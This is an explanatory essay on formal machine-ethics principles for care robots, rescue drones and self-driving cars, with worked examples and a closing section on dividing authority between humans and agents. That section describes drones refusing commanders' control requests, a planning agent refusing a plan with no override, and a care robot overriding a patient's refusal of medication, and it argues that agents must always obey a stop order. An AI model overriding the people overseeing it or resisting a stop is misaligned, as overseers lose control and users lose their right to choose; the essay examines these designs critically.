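The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a looser principle, the doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. It would permit, for example, diverting the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five, where the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. Whether it would permit the care robot's lie depends on whether the robot's list of intentions includes the false belief. Lindner and colleagues list only the lie and Mr Smith's health, so triple effect would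 permit the lie. This seems wrong, because a robot that lies to motivate someone needs him to believe the lie.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a later version that makes an exception for self-sacrifice. An agent may use harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself. This exception fits a drone that wrecks itself in an empty field, provided no casualty was relying on it. This version also tests whether the agent believes its action is allowed and does enough good. A drone that mistakenly believed the field was empty could therefore pass. That may be a fair judgment of its reasoning, but it is not evidence that its design is safe.

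### Whether intentions matter

Suppose the bystander hates the person on the side track and throws the switch only to kill him. The five still live, but the bystander's action now fails conditions 2 and 3. Double effect therefore forbids it, although it would permit the same action by someone who meant to save the five.

Thomson considered such verdicts absurd. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to reply that this depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or the children. He needs to think about the factory, the hospital and the war, not his own intentions. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), arguing that we can usually judge from an intention how well someone made a decision, and perhaps how much to blame them, but not whether the act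 was permissible.

Defenders of double effect reply that intentions affect what people do next. A pilot who wants the children dead may come back if they survive. Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter because they help predict what people will do, but then the expected harm explains why the act is wrong. Warren Quinn defended double effect differently, by asking whether the agent's plan uses the victims. Condition 4 is broadly similar, and a program can test it from the causal equations without any information about the agent's mind.

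Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend the doctrine partly on the grounds that it fits most people's judgements and that criminal law requires malicious intentions. The legal argument is weaker than it looks because courts decide whether a person is guilty. Scanlon agrees that intentions matter for blame, but that is a separate question from whether an action is permitted.

The objection seems convincing against conditions 2 and 3 when the agent is a machine. In the causal agency model, an engineer can reverse a verdict by editing the list of intentions, even if the machine's behaviour stays the same. The list is still worth checking during design review, because an agent whose goals include an injury is likely to behave badly in situations nobody modelled.

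### Treating people merely as means

Kant's rule is never to treat anyone merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, express this rule by extending the causal model with the people involved, the goals of each action, and a record of how each action and consequence affects each person.

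- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects them positively and none affects them negatively.
- On the narrow reading, an action treats a person as a means if the action or one of its results affects them and also causes one of the goals.
- On the broad reading, an action treats a person as a means if the action or any of its direct consequences affects them.

The rule permits an action when, for every person p,

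Means(p) → End(p)

In words, the action must treat as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

The narrow reading of the rule permits throwing the switch, because the death on the side track does not help save the five. The broad reading forbids it, because throwing the switch affects the person on the side track and none of the action's goals benefits that person. Both readings permit refraining, because it uses nobody. Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that tells the agent to choose, from the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. The bystander must then throw the switch on the narrow reading, but can only refrain on the broad reading, which leaves the five to die.

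In the boat case, the verdict depends on whether the engineer records that the throw itself affects the heaviest person. If so, the crew treat that person as a means and not as an end, and both readings forbid the throw. If the engineer records only the death, the but-for test again fails to connect the death to the crew, and both readings permit the throw. The first record is surely correct, since being thrown into the sea affects a person.

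Both readings permit the care robot's lie. The robot uses Mr Smith's false belief as a means, but its goal is his health, so it also treats him as an end. But Kant condemned lying, and he objected to false promises because the other person could not possibly agree to such treatment. The formal rule depends on whether the person benefits, not on whether they could agree. For the same reason, it permits amputating a leg to save the patient's life, which the doctrine of double effect forbids because the harm is a means.

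The rule can also forbid actions that harm nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy. The rule forbids the gift, even though everyone benefits, because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. By the same logic, a person may take a taxi only if the driver's earnings are among their goals. Adding Alice's happiness to Bob's goals would make the gift permissible without changing anything he does, so the rule is open to the same objection about intentions as double effect.

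Olson formalises another of Kant's tests, which asks whether everyone could act in the same way. The agent states its action together with its purpose, such as "I will make a false promise to get money for travel". The program then replaces the names with variables to describe a world in which everyone with that purpose does the same:

for every person a: if a wills to have travel money, then there is a person b to whom a makes a false promise

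The test permits the action only if it would still achieve its purpose in that world. A false promise would fail, because nobody would believe it. The care robot's lie would probably fail too, since patients would soon stop believing a story that every care robot told. Two formal versions of Kant's ethics can therefore give different verdicts on the same lie.

Olson's test requires enough facts about how people would respond, but no built-in list of wrong actions. The result also depends on how specifically the agent describes its plan. An agent might make almost any action pass by adding details like "when my patient is called Smith and the day is Tuesday", so Olson leaves such conditions out for now.

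### When no option is permitted

Every option is bad for a drone that has lost communication. The illustrative utilities range from −1 for crashing into an empty field to −10 for hitting people, with −3 for continuing to wait. The table below applies both of Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's principles to the drone and stadium cases.

| Situation | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communication, field in reach | Crash into the field | Permits nothing |
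| The same, but wrecking the drone scores 0 | Crash into the field | Crash into the field |
| Lost communication, no field in reach | Keep waiting | Permits nothing |
| Failing battery over the stadium | Whichever crash scores higher, or either if they tie | Permits nothing if both scores are negative |

In the stadium case, the utilitarian judgment depends entirely on the scores the engineer assigns to hitting people and hitting the aircraft. If the engineer reuses the scores for lost communication, hitting people gets −10 and hitting something in the air gets −6, so the drone should climb into the aircraft. But the −6 was for an unknown object, and if the engineer assigns −20 to hitting an aircraft full of passengers, the drone should crash into the crowd.

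The do-no-harm principle forbids every option when even the best one has negative utility. The utilitarian and Pareto principles always permit at least one option, because some option must have the highest total utility and no other option can dominate it. Double effect, like do-no-harm, can forbid every option, as it does in the case where the robot must either kill three people or bake a cake and both have negative utility.

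An empty set of permitted actions is the formal equivalent of a strict dilemma, because the agent breaks the principle whatever it does. A person might refuse to choose, but a drone that is running out of battery will come down somewhere whether or not it chooses. Its designers therefore have to specify what it does when no action is permitted, and they have three main choices.

**Least harm.** The drone takes the option with the highest utility, even though do-no-harm forbids it. In the drone model, this is the utilitarian choice. Do-no-harm then affects the drone's choice only when a harmless option exists, and the drone follows utilitarian ethics in the emergencies that worried the designers. If the designers adopted do-no-harm because they didn't want a machine to trade one person's injury for another's, this solution defeats their purpose.

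With a **fixed fallback**, the drone carries out an action that people agreed on in advance, such as descending slowly with an alarm sounding. The fallback is predictable, and people can debate it before anyone is in danger. It works without radio contact and doesn't require the drone to rank victims. But it may be a poor choice in an unforeseen situation. Continuing to wait would be a natural fallback for many machines, but it is what makes a drone without communication dangerous.

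The drone can pass the choice to a human commander, who may know something that the model omits and can be held accountable for the result. This is impossible while communication is down and unrealistic with a few seconds of battery left. It could work for an emergency landing if the drone reports its low battery early enough.

The best arrangement probably combines all three. The drone should ask a person if it has contact and enough time, and otherwise use a fallback written for that dilemma. The designers can compare harms when they choose the fallback, and record why they chose it. They still have to rank the possible victims, but they do so before the emergency.

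### When principles disagree

A team that uses several principles also needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. The simplest way is to choose one principle and ignore the rest. Anyone can then predict and check what the agent will do, but the agent has all of that principle's faults. A strictly utilitarian care robot, for example, would lie to Mr Smith whenever the expected gain to his health was large enough.

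Whether an action is permitted also depends heavily on the utilities that engineers assign to its outcomes. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn consider a drone that hides its route from another team's drone to benefit its own user. They say that both the utilitarian principle and do-no-harm would forbid this, although the utilitarian principle permits the lie to Mr Smith. The utilitarian principle is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the assigned utilities.

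A team could instead allow an action only if every principle permits it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that more people may accept a plan that satisfies several principles. But each added principle can only shrink the set of permitted actions. In the lying case, double effect forbids the lie and the utilitarian principle forbids refraining, so neither option is permitted. Added principles also don't necessarily provide independent support. The Pareto principle permits everything the utilitarian principle permits, so its agreement adds no support to a utilitarian permission. A majority vote would have the same problem, because every option with a utilitarian vote would automatically get a second vote from the Pareto principle.

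The remaining method is to refer disputed cases to a person. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles conflict can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask people what they think is right. They also cite research in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult, so disagreement may be a useful sign that a case needs human attention. Agreement is a less reliable sign that a robot can act alone, because all three principles in their table permit throwing someone off a sinking boat, which few people would want a robot to do without asking.

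The care robot has time to consult people before it acts. It can leave Mr Smith alone for a day while a nurse or his family considers whether deceiving him is acceptable, or he can say in advance what kinds of persuasion he will tolerate. The drone usually has no time to consult anyone, so its engineers should apply the principles to every listed dilemma before the first flight. Where the principles give different verdicts, a named person can choose an action and give reasons, and the team can write that choice into the rules.

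## Judging whole plans and uncertain outcomes

Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss harm that they cause in combination. Suppose a care robot gives its user a sleeping tablet and, an hour later, a strong painkiller. Each drug is safe alone, so the check approves both, but together they slow the user's breathing dangerously.

The same program can also reject a good plan. Suppose an agent that runs a local power grid cuts power to a flooded street so that rescuers can enter, and then restores it. If the blackout scores −3 while it lasts and the rescue scores +10, the total falls from 0 to −3, rises to 7 and ends at 10. The first step alone is worse than doing nothing, so a utilitarian agent that judged one step at a time would never take it.

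### Principles for whole plans

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the principles for single actions to sequences of actions. Its model contains the agent's actions, its goal, and timed events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a trolley rolling forward. Actions and facts both have utilities. A plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of all the facts that are true when it ends. A harm is a fact with negative utility.

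| Principle | It permits a plan if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in the plan has negative utility |
| Utilitarian | No state the agent could have reached has a higher total than the plan's final state |
| Do-no-harm | Every harm in the final state would remain if the agent skipped any selection of the plan's steps |
| Asimovian | Every harm in the final state would also be there at the end of every alternative plan |
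| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No harm in the final state is a means to a goal |
| Double effect | The plan passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm rules, its goals include something good and nothing bad, and its final total is above 0 |

Do-no-harm rules out giving the sleeping tablet with the painkiller, because skipping either prevents the harm. The phrase "any selection" matters when each of two steps would cause the harm on its own. If the robot gives two tablets and either would make the user ill, skipping one doesn't prevent the illness but skipping both does, which shows that the robot is the cause. This fixes the but-for test when the agent supplies both causes, but not in the sinking boat case, where the second cause is the sea.

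Do-no-harm judges only the final state, so it allows an agent to hurt someone and heal them later. An engineer who objects can add a fact such as "the user has been in pain", which stays true once it becomes true. The rule is stricter about undoing a benefit. It rejects a plan in which a robot bandages a wound and then removes the bandage, because the robot could have avoided the harm by leaving the bandage on, even though the user ends up no worse off than before. An earlier rule by Weld and Etzioni (1994) accepts any harm already present at the start.

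Sometimes this strictness looks arbitrary. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, describes a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a board while a train approaches a crate on the track. The player pushes a different crate to its goal, and the train hits the one on the track. Without the player's opening move, a later push would have accidentally knocked that crate clear. The plan therefore breaks the rule, although the train would also have hit the crate if the player had done nothing.

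The last condition of double effect has a more serious flaw for disaster response. Suppose twenty people have already died, counted as −1 each, and a plan saves five others, counted as +1 each, without hurting anyone. The final total is −15, so double effect forbids the rescue. The engineer can avoid this by leaving the earlier deaths out of the model, but a better condition would compare the final total with the total if the agent did nothing.

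### The switch and the footbridge

In the model of the switch case, the bystander can pull a lever at time 0. The trolley rolls onto the selected track at time 1 and, at time 2, hits whoever is there. In the footbridge case, the bystander can instead push a man into the trolley's path. In both cases, the total is 4 for acting and −4 for doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues also assign a value to the act itself, which is −1 for pushing the man and 0 for pulling the lever.

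| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

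The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting it from the effects of the plan's actions and checking whether the plan still achieves its goal. The death on the side track is again a side effect. But if pushing the man did not leave him dead on the track, he would still be on the bridge and the trolley would kill the five. His death is therefore a means, and the push is forbidden under double effect for two reasons.

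Both reasons depend on how the engineer writes the model. It uses a single fact, "dead on the track", to represent both the man's death and the obstacle that stops the trolley. If the engineer splits this into "on the track" and "dead", the program can delete the death and leave the obstacle, so the death is no longer a means. If the engineer also gives pushing a utility of 0, double effect permits it. The model therefore matches most people's judgement of the footbridge case only because of the engineer's choices.

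The Asimovian rule takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Let H(π) be the set of harms at the end of plan π. The rule permits π when

H(π) ⊆ H(π′) for every alternative plan π′

In the switch case, H is {the one dies} if the bystander pulls the lever and {the five die} otherwise. Neither set contains the other, so each option includes a death that the other avoids, and both fail. The footbridge case has the same two sets. Lindner and colleagues define a plan as a sequence that reaches the goal, here saving the five. By that definition, doing nothing would not count as an alternative, and both pulling and pushing would pass. However, their own verdicts treat doing nothing as an alternative.

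The rule does permit throwing the heaviest person overboard in the boat case, because that person would die either way and refraining would add three deaths. But it permits nothing whenever a rescue causes any avoidable harm. If a drone can reach a casualty only by landing on a parked car, the rule forbids both landing, which would dent the roof, and staying away, which would leave the casualty without help. A designer who adopts the Asimovian rule therefore needs a fallback for many ordinary rescues as well as for tragic choices.

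### What it costs to check a plan

Checking the deontological rule takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The program reads through the plan once and looks up the utility of each action. This takes little computation because the rule still judges each step alone, which is also why it would approve the sleeping tablet and the painkiller.

To check a plan against do-no-harm, the program must consider every combination of steps the agent might have skipped. A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ combinations, so ten steps give 1,024 and twenty-two give 4,194,304. The problem is co-NP-complete, like working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires. A single combination that avoids the harm shows that the plan violates the principle. Such a combination is easy to confirm once found, but finding it may take an exponential search. Do-no-instrumental-harm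 and double effect are in the same class, because the program must try removing every combination of a harmful effect's occurrences.

Checking a plan against the utilitarian or Asimovian rule is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as checking the earlier rules and probably harder. The program must consider entirely different plans as well as shortened versions of the original, since the agent might have acted differently from the start. For the utilitarian rule, it looks for any reachable state with a higher total utility. For the Asimovian rule, it takes each harm in the final state and looks for another plan that ends without it. The better plan may be too long to write out. The search needs only moderate memory but can take an enormous amount of time.

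This computational difficulty arises when a planner can combine actions freely. It doesn't affect a drone that chooses between six listed crash sites, because comparing six numbers is trivial. A team that cannot finish searching the possible plans can still report that its plan is the best of those it compared, but the utilitarian rule requires a plan that is at least as good as every possible alternative.

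These are also worst cases, and Benninger's tests indicate when they occur in practice. In one puzzle, the shortest solution takes five steps and kills a cat, while the shortest harmless one takes twenty-two. The fastest version of the program found the harmless plan in 0.17 seconds. Benninger then added an unpreventable train crash at the first step. The same version now needed more than twelve minutes, and three of the five versions reached the one-hour time limit.

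The program can skip the search when a state contains no harm. The crash put a harm into almost every state, so the program had to confirm each time that the player had not caused it. A disaster area is full of harms that the drones did not cause, so their planner would probably be slow for the same reason.

### When the agent is unsure what is good

So far, the agent has known the utility of every outcome. In their paper on the HERA library, Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption for Stuart Armstrong's "cake or death" problem, in which the robot can bake a cake or kill three people. The robot doesn't know whether people value cakes, deaths, both or neither, so it considers four models and gives each a probability of 0.25. In each model, cakes score +1 or −1, and the three deaths score +3 or −3.

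The robot learns from praise and condemnation. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that the figures for condemnation are the reverse. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each model by the probability of the observation under that model, then divides by the sum of the products:

new P(M) = P(observation given M) × old P(M) ÷ sum of these products for all models

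When someone praises a cake, the four products are 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50. When someone condemns killing, they are 0.08, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.08, which also add up to 0.50.

| Model | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of killing | The utilitarian principle permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: both bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Baking |
| M2: only cakes good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | Baking |
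| M3: only deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Killing |
| M4: both good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Killing |

The robot's belief that an action is permissible is the total probability of the models in which a principle permits it. For baking under the utilitarian principle, that is M1 and M2:

- at the start, 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50
- after the praise, 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50
- after the condemnation, 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80

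The praise does not change the utilitarian verdict, which depends only on whether deaths are good or bad, because three deaths count for more than a cake in every model. Double effect permits baking whenever cakes are good, so the belief that baking is permissible rises to 0.80 at once and stays there. Under the Pareto principle, the belief starts at 0.75 for both actions and ends at 0.96 for baking and 0.36 for killing.

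That last figure shows why belief in permissibility is a poor guide to action on its own, since it treats wrongly baking a cake and wrongly killing three people as equally serious mistakes. Expected utility at least accounts for the stakes. After both observations, killing scores 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8 and baking scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Under this learning rule, a single joke or malicious remark can also mislead the robot. If a third person now praises killing, the four probabilities return to 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40, and the belief that baking is permissible falls back to 0.50. An engineer should therefore fix the value of human life in advance and let the robot learn only about matters such as baking cakes.

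If a robot tells people how unsure it is, they may judge it differently. *Felix Lindner Publications* summarises a pilot study by Lindner and Hanna Stellmach in which 80 people watched a robot explain its decision in a dilemma. The results suggest that participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action if it expressed uncertainty.

### The aircraft that might survive

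If the drone over the stadium climbs, it will hit an aircraft, but the aircraft might survive. The model in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* cannot represent this uncertainty because it allows each action only one consequence.

An expected-harm rule can. Let p be the probability that the collision brings the aircraft down. The scores below are illustrative.

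| Action | Outcome | Probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash into the stadium | Injured spectators | 1 | 10 |
| Climb | The aircraft lands safely with some damage | 1 − p | 2 |
| Climb | The aircraft goes down | p | 20 |

The expected harm of climbing is 2(1 − p) + 20p = 2 + 18p. Climbing is the better option when

2 + 18p < 10, so p < 8/18 ≈ 0.44

If C is the harm to the crowd, d the harm from a damaged aircraft and D the harm from a lost one, the verdict changes at

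p* = (C − d) ÷ (D − d)

The threshold is sensitive to all three numbers. If the falling aircraft would also hit the stadium, D might be 30, which would lower the threshold to 8/28, or about 0.29. If a lost aircraft scores 100, the threshold drops to about 0.08. If the drone has an even chance of hitting anyone in the stands, the expected harm there is 5 and the threshold is 3/18, or about 0.17.

The sizes of the scores now matter as well as their order, and the sizes are hard to defend. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) object in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries count as much as one death, which few people would accept.

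A worst-case rule avoids probabilities by comparing only the worst result of each action. The worst result of climbing has a harm of 20 and the worst result of crashing into the stadium has a harm of 10, so the drone crashes into the stadium whatever the value of p. Even if only one collision in a thousand would bring the aircraft down, the drone would injure people for certain to avoid that risk. The choice also depends on which outcomes the engineer lists. If the engineer adds the possibility that the crash kills several spectators, with a harm of 30, the drone climbs instead.

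Dennis and Fisher describe another method without probabilities, in which the agent prefers plans that violate the fewest and least serious principles. The engineer must then decide whether a collision that might kill people violates the principle against harming them. Answering yes treats p as 1 and answering no treats it as 0, so the comparison of plans ignores the uncertainty.

For this case, expected harm seems the better guide to the amount of damage, as long as the team treats p as a range. If all plausible values fall on the same side of the threshold, the team doesn't need the exact figure. If the range includes the threshold, the calculation does not settle the choice, and the case should stay on the list of open dilemmas. The team could still use the drone study's model by entering expected harms as single utilities. With p = 0.3, climbing has an expected harm of 7.4. Because the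 model accepts only whole numbers, the entries would be multiplied by ten, giving −74 and −100. The assumed probability should appear beside them because the model no longer shows it.

### Judging a decision by its possible regrets

Expected harm still reduces every moral consideration to one number. Kolker and colleagues point out that the plan-level principles above assume that the result of every action is certain, and they look for an alternative that can handle chance and several moral theories together. Their method adapts hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A person imagines each way a decision might turn out and asks whether they would then have reason to regret it. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) applied the method to single actions, and the 2025 paper extends it to policies, which specify an action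 for every state the agent may reach.

An outcome gives reason for regret under a moral theory if another policy could have led to a better outcome by that theory and was already preferable under it when the agent made its choice. A bad result from a reasonable risk is therefore no cause for regret. For each policy, the program calculates the probability of regret under each theory and adds these probabilities to get the policy's non-acceptability. It chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

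Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the next two hours, so he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Each death scores −10.

| Policy | Expected utility | Regret under utilitarianism | Regret under an absolute rule against theft | Non-acceptability |
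|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for two hours | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal now | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the two theories are ranked equally, the method selects waiting, and Hal will probably die. This is because waiting causes regret only if he dies, whereas stealing is certain to break the rule. The people responsible for the system can avoid this result by ranking utilitarianism above the rule, which cancels the objection to stealing, but they then have to make the moral judgement themselves, as with every other method here.

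In a longer version of the story with twenty time steps, Kolker and colleagues' planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But it compared at most eight policies in each test, so these times are weak evidence of how fast it would be for a drone team with many more choices.

If utilitarianism is the only theory in the stadium case, the method always favours the policy with the lowest expected harm, because that policy can never cause regret. If the designers add a rule, ranked equally with utilitarianism, against diverting danger onto people who were safe, climbing is certain to break it. When p is below 0.44, crashing into the stadium is also certain to cause regret, because the aircraft might have survived and climbing had the lower expected harm. Both options then have a non-acceptability of 1.

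Kolker and colleagues' extended version breaks such ties by choosing the policy with the lowest non-moral cost. That would be sensible for a delivery route, but here the drone would choose between spectators and passengers according to which crash would cost its owner less. Designers should treat such a tie like any other conflict between principles and settle it in advance.

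## Dividing authority between humans and agents

An ethical principle can identify the least bad place for a failing drone to crash, but it doesn't settle whether the drone or its commander should choose. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use the term "controllability dilemma" for cases where it is unclear which member of a team should have authority over an action. They say such dilemmas arise because people may react too slowly, or tire and lose focus when they watch many drones, and because drones have a limited sensing range.

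### The drone team's disputes

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* has a rule for each of five disputes, and each rule gives authority to the side the paper treats as better informed.

| Dispute | Rule | Who the rule treats as better informed |
|---|---|---|
| A bronze commander asks for manual control | The drone agrees unless it is avoiding an intruder, above its safe altitude or low on battery | The drone in an emergency, otherwise the commander |
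| The silver commander wants to change a drone's route | The same exceptions apply | The same |
| The silver commander asks the planning agent for a new plan | The planning agent refuses if the plan needs a drone that a bronze commander is flying by hand | The bronze commander at the controls |
| A failing drone must hit its team's hangar or a public car park | It may hit the hangar only with the silver commander's permission | The silver commander |
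| A drone from another team asks for a drone's route and availability | The drone must answer if the other is in flight, but may conceal its status if the other is on the ground | The drone that receives the request, which judges whether the other needs to know |

The first rule is reasonable because an evasive manoeuvre takes seconds and a person watching a video feed sees the danger late. But it tests only the drone's condition, so it would give an exhausted commander control of a working drone, even though Abeywickrama and Ramchurn suggest that head-mounted displays could monitor commanders' attention. The rule also relies on the drone to judge whether there is an emergency, so a faulty sensor that kept reporting an intruder would lock the commander out just when a person most needed to take over. The drone's refusal to hand over control should therefore expire after a few seconds unless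 a second sensor confirms the danger.

The dispute over planning arises when one drone loses contact. The silver commander stops the others and asks for a plan that reassigns the lost drone's task. The planning agent refuses, which prevents the plan from taking a drone away from someone who is using it, but the rule behind this refusal doesn't compare how important the two tasks are. A bronze commander inspecting an empty shed could block a plan to reach a trapped family, and the silver commander would have no way to override the refusal.

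The rule on concealment assumes that a drone on the ground is in no danger, but a drone about to launch needs information about which drones are already in the air. The rule also works only if the drone receiving the request can determine whether the requesting drone is flying. In the model, every agent's actions are visible to all, whereas a real drone might have to rely on another team's report. Permission to withhold a route should not extend to giving a false one, which could cause a collision.

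### The hangar and the car park

In the hangar case, a sudden fault forces a drone down, and it can reach only the hangar that holds its own team's aircraft and critical equipment or a public car park full of vehicles. The drone asks the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar. If the commander refuses, it hits the car park.

The commander may know things the drone cannot see, such as whether mechanics are working inside or whether the hangar holds the last spare drones for the search. But the commander also has a stake in the outcome. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn mention that the hangar may contain critical personal assets, and their rule doesn't require the commander to give a reason for refusing, so a refusal that protects the commander's belongings has the same effect as one that protects a mechanic.

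The rule also favours the team over the public, because the drone needs consent to damage the property of the people who launched it but not to damage the cars of strangers who never agreed to the risk.

A small calculation shows when asking the commander helps. Suppose crashing into the hangar causes a harm of 3 if it is empty and 20 if someone is inside, while crashing into the car park causes a harm of 8. The drone knows only the probability that someone is in the hangar. An honest commander knows whether anyone is there and picks the less harmful site, while a self-interested one always picks the car park to protect the hangar.

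| Probability that someone is inside | Drone decides alone | Honest commander | Self-interested commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 (car park) | 5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 (hangar) | 3.5 | 8 |

In the first row, asking can only help, because a self-interested commander makes the same choice as the drone. In the second, asking saves 1.2 units of harm if the commander is honest and adds 3.3 if not. If b is the probability that the commander is self-interested, asking is better when

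3.5(1 − b) + 8b < 4.7, so b < 1.2/4.5 ≈ 0.27

The team can reduce this risk by having the drone ask for a fact instead of a decision. A question such as "Is anyone in the hangar?" uses the commander's knowledge without giving weight to the commander's interests. The commander could still lie, but investigators can check a factual answer afterwards.

The argument for letting the drone choose is that it can act in time, sees the car park through its own camera and owns nothing in the hangar. But its impartiality depends on who set its utilities. If the team's engineers gave their own equipment a high value, the drone would have the same bias as the commander, and the bias would be harder to notice.

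Apart from the person's knowledge, the strongest argument for human authorisation is that a person can be held responsible for the choice. That argument is weak if the person has no time to think. Let T be the number of seconds until the drone can no longer reach both sites, and m the number it needs to receive an answer and turn. The commander then has T − m seconds to read the question, consider it and reply. If T = 6 and m = 2, the commander has four seconds.

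The commander will therefore often fail to answer. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn say that without authorisation the drone must hit the car park, but their formal rules require a yes or a no at the next step, so the model doesn't cover a commander who stays silent. This default also protects the hangar, so a self-interested commander can save it by not answering. The default matters at least as much as the authorisation, and someone without a stake in the hangar should choose it.

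### Handing over or deciding in advance

In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions on a Road*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose a self-driving car that passes its hardest choices to the driver. An ethical agent scores the plans and recommends the best one to the agent that drives. Keeping road users or passengers safe scores 10, and obeying traffic rules scores 9. If a pedestrian hurries across while the car has a green light, braking scores 10 and driving on scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. If a car is also close behind, two plans score 10 each, and the ethical agent tells the driver to take over.

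Handing control to the driver when the plans' scores tie gives the driver control when there is least time to use it. A tie doesn't show that the driver knows more. A handover at the junction also fits poorly with the German Ethics Commission's rules, which the design draws on, because one of them requires a vehicle to reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency.

The alternative is for people to exercise their authority beforehand. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a care robot whose user refuses medication. Doctors, carers and patients decide whether autonomy or the prevention of harm comes first, and the robot only carries out the resulting rules:

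- If the medicine is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot gives it and calls support within a minute.
- If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot has two hours.
- If it is not critical, such as a vitamin, the robot accepts the refusal and keeps count. After ten refusals in a row, it calls support.

The first two rules allow the robot to override the user. That seems wrong when the user is a competent adult, since medical ethics generally recognises a patient's right to refuse treatment. Urgency is a good reason to fetch a person quickly, but it does not make the user's refusal invalid. Townsend and colleagues had not yet consulted stakeholders, so the priorities are illustrations. Their example also shows how a decision can change when it is translated into code. The written rule applies the two-hour limit to medicines of moderate or low urgency,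 but the coded rule applies it only to those of low urgency.

They do offer a useful way to choose a default, which is to ask stakeholders to imagine that they don't know which position they will occupy. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. People choosing the drone's default would not know whether they owned an aircraft in the hangar or a car outside it, so they would have little reason to give the team's property special protection.

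### Refusing a request and obeying a stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act appears to conflict with any rule that lets an agent refuse a person. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

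These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The Act leaves drones mainly to aviation law, so Article 14 would not bind them directly. It could bind a planning agent that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, which is one of the listed uses.

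Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, has a stricter rule for the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if it can finish it only by working around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft, which it opened to public consultation. The code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

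The conflict is smaller than it looks because the right to stop a machine is narrower than the right to steer it. The drones may refuse to hand over control or to accept a new route, but if the silver commander orders them to stop after another drone loses contact, they must always be on standby at the next step.

This difference makes sense because people can still give another order to an agent that refuses to hit someone, but an agent that refuses to stop takes that freedom away. An agent may also refuse to stop because of the same fault that made someone want to stop it.

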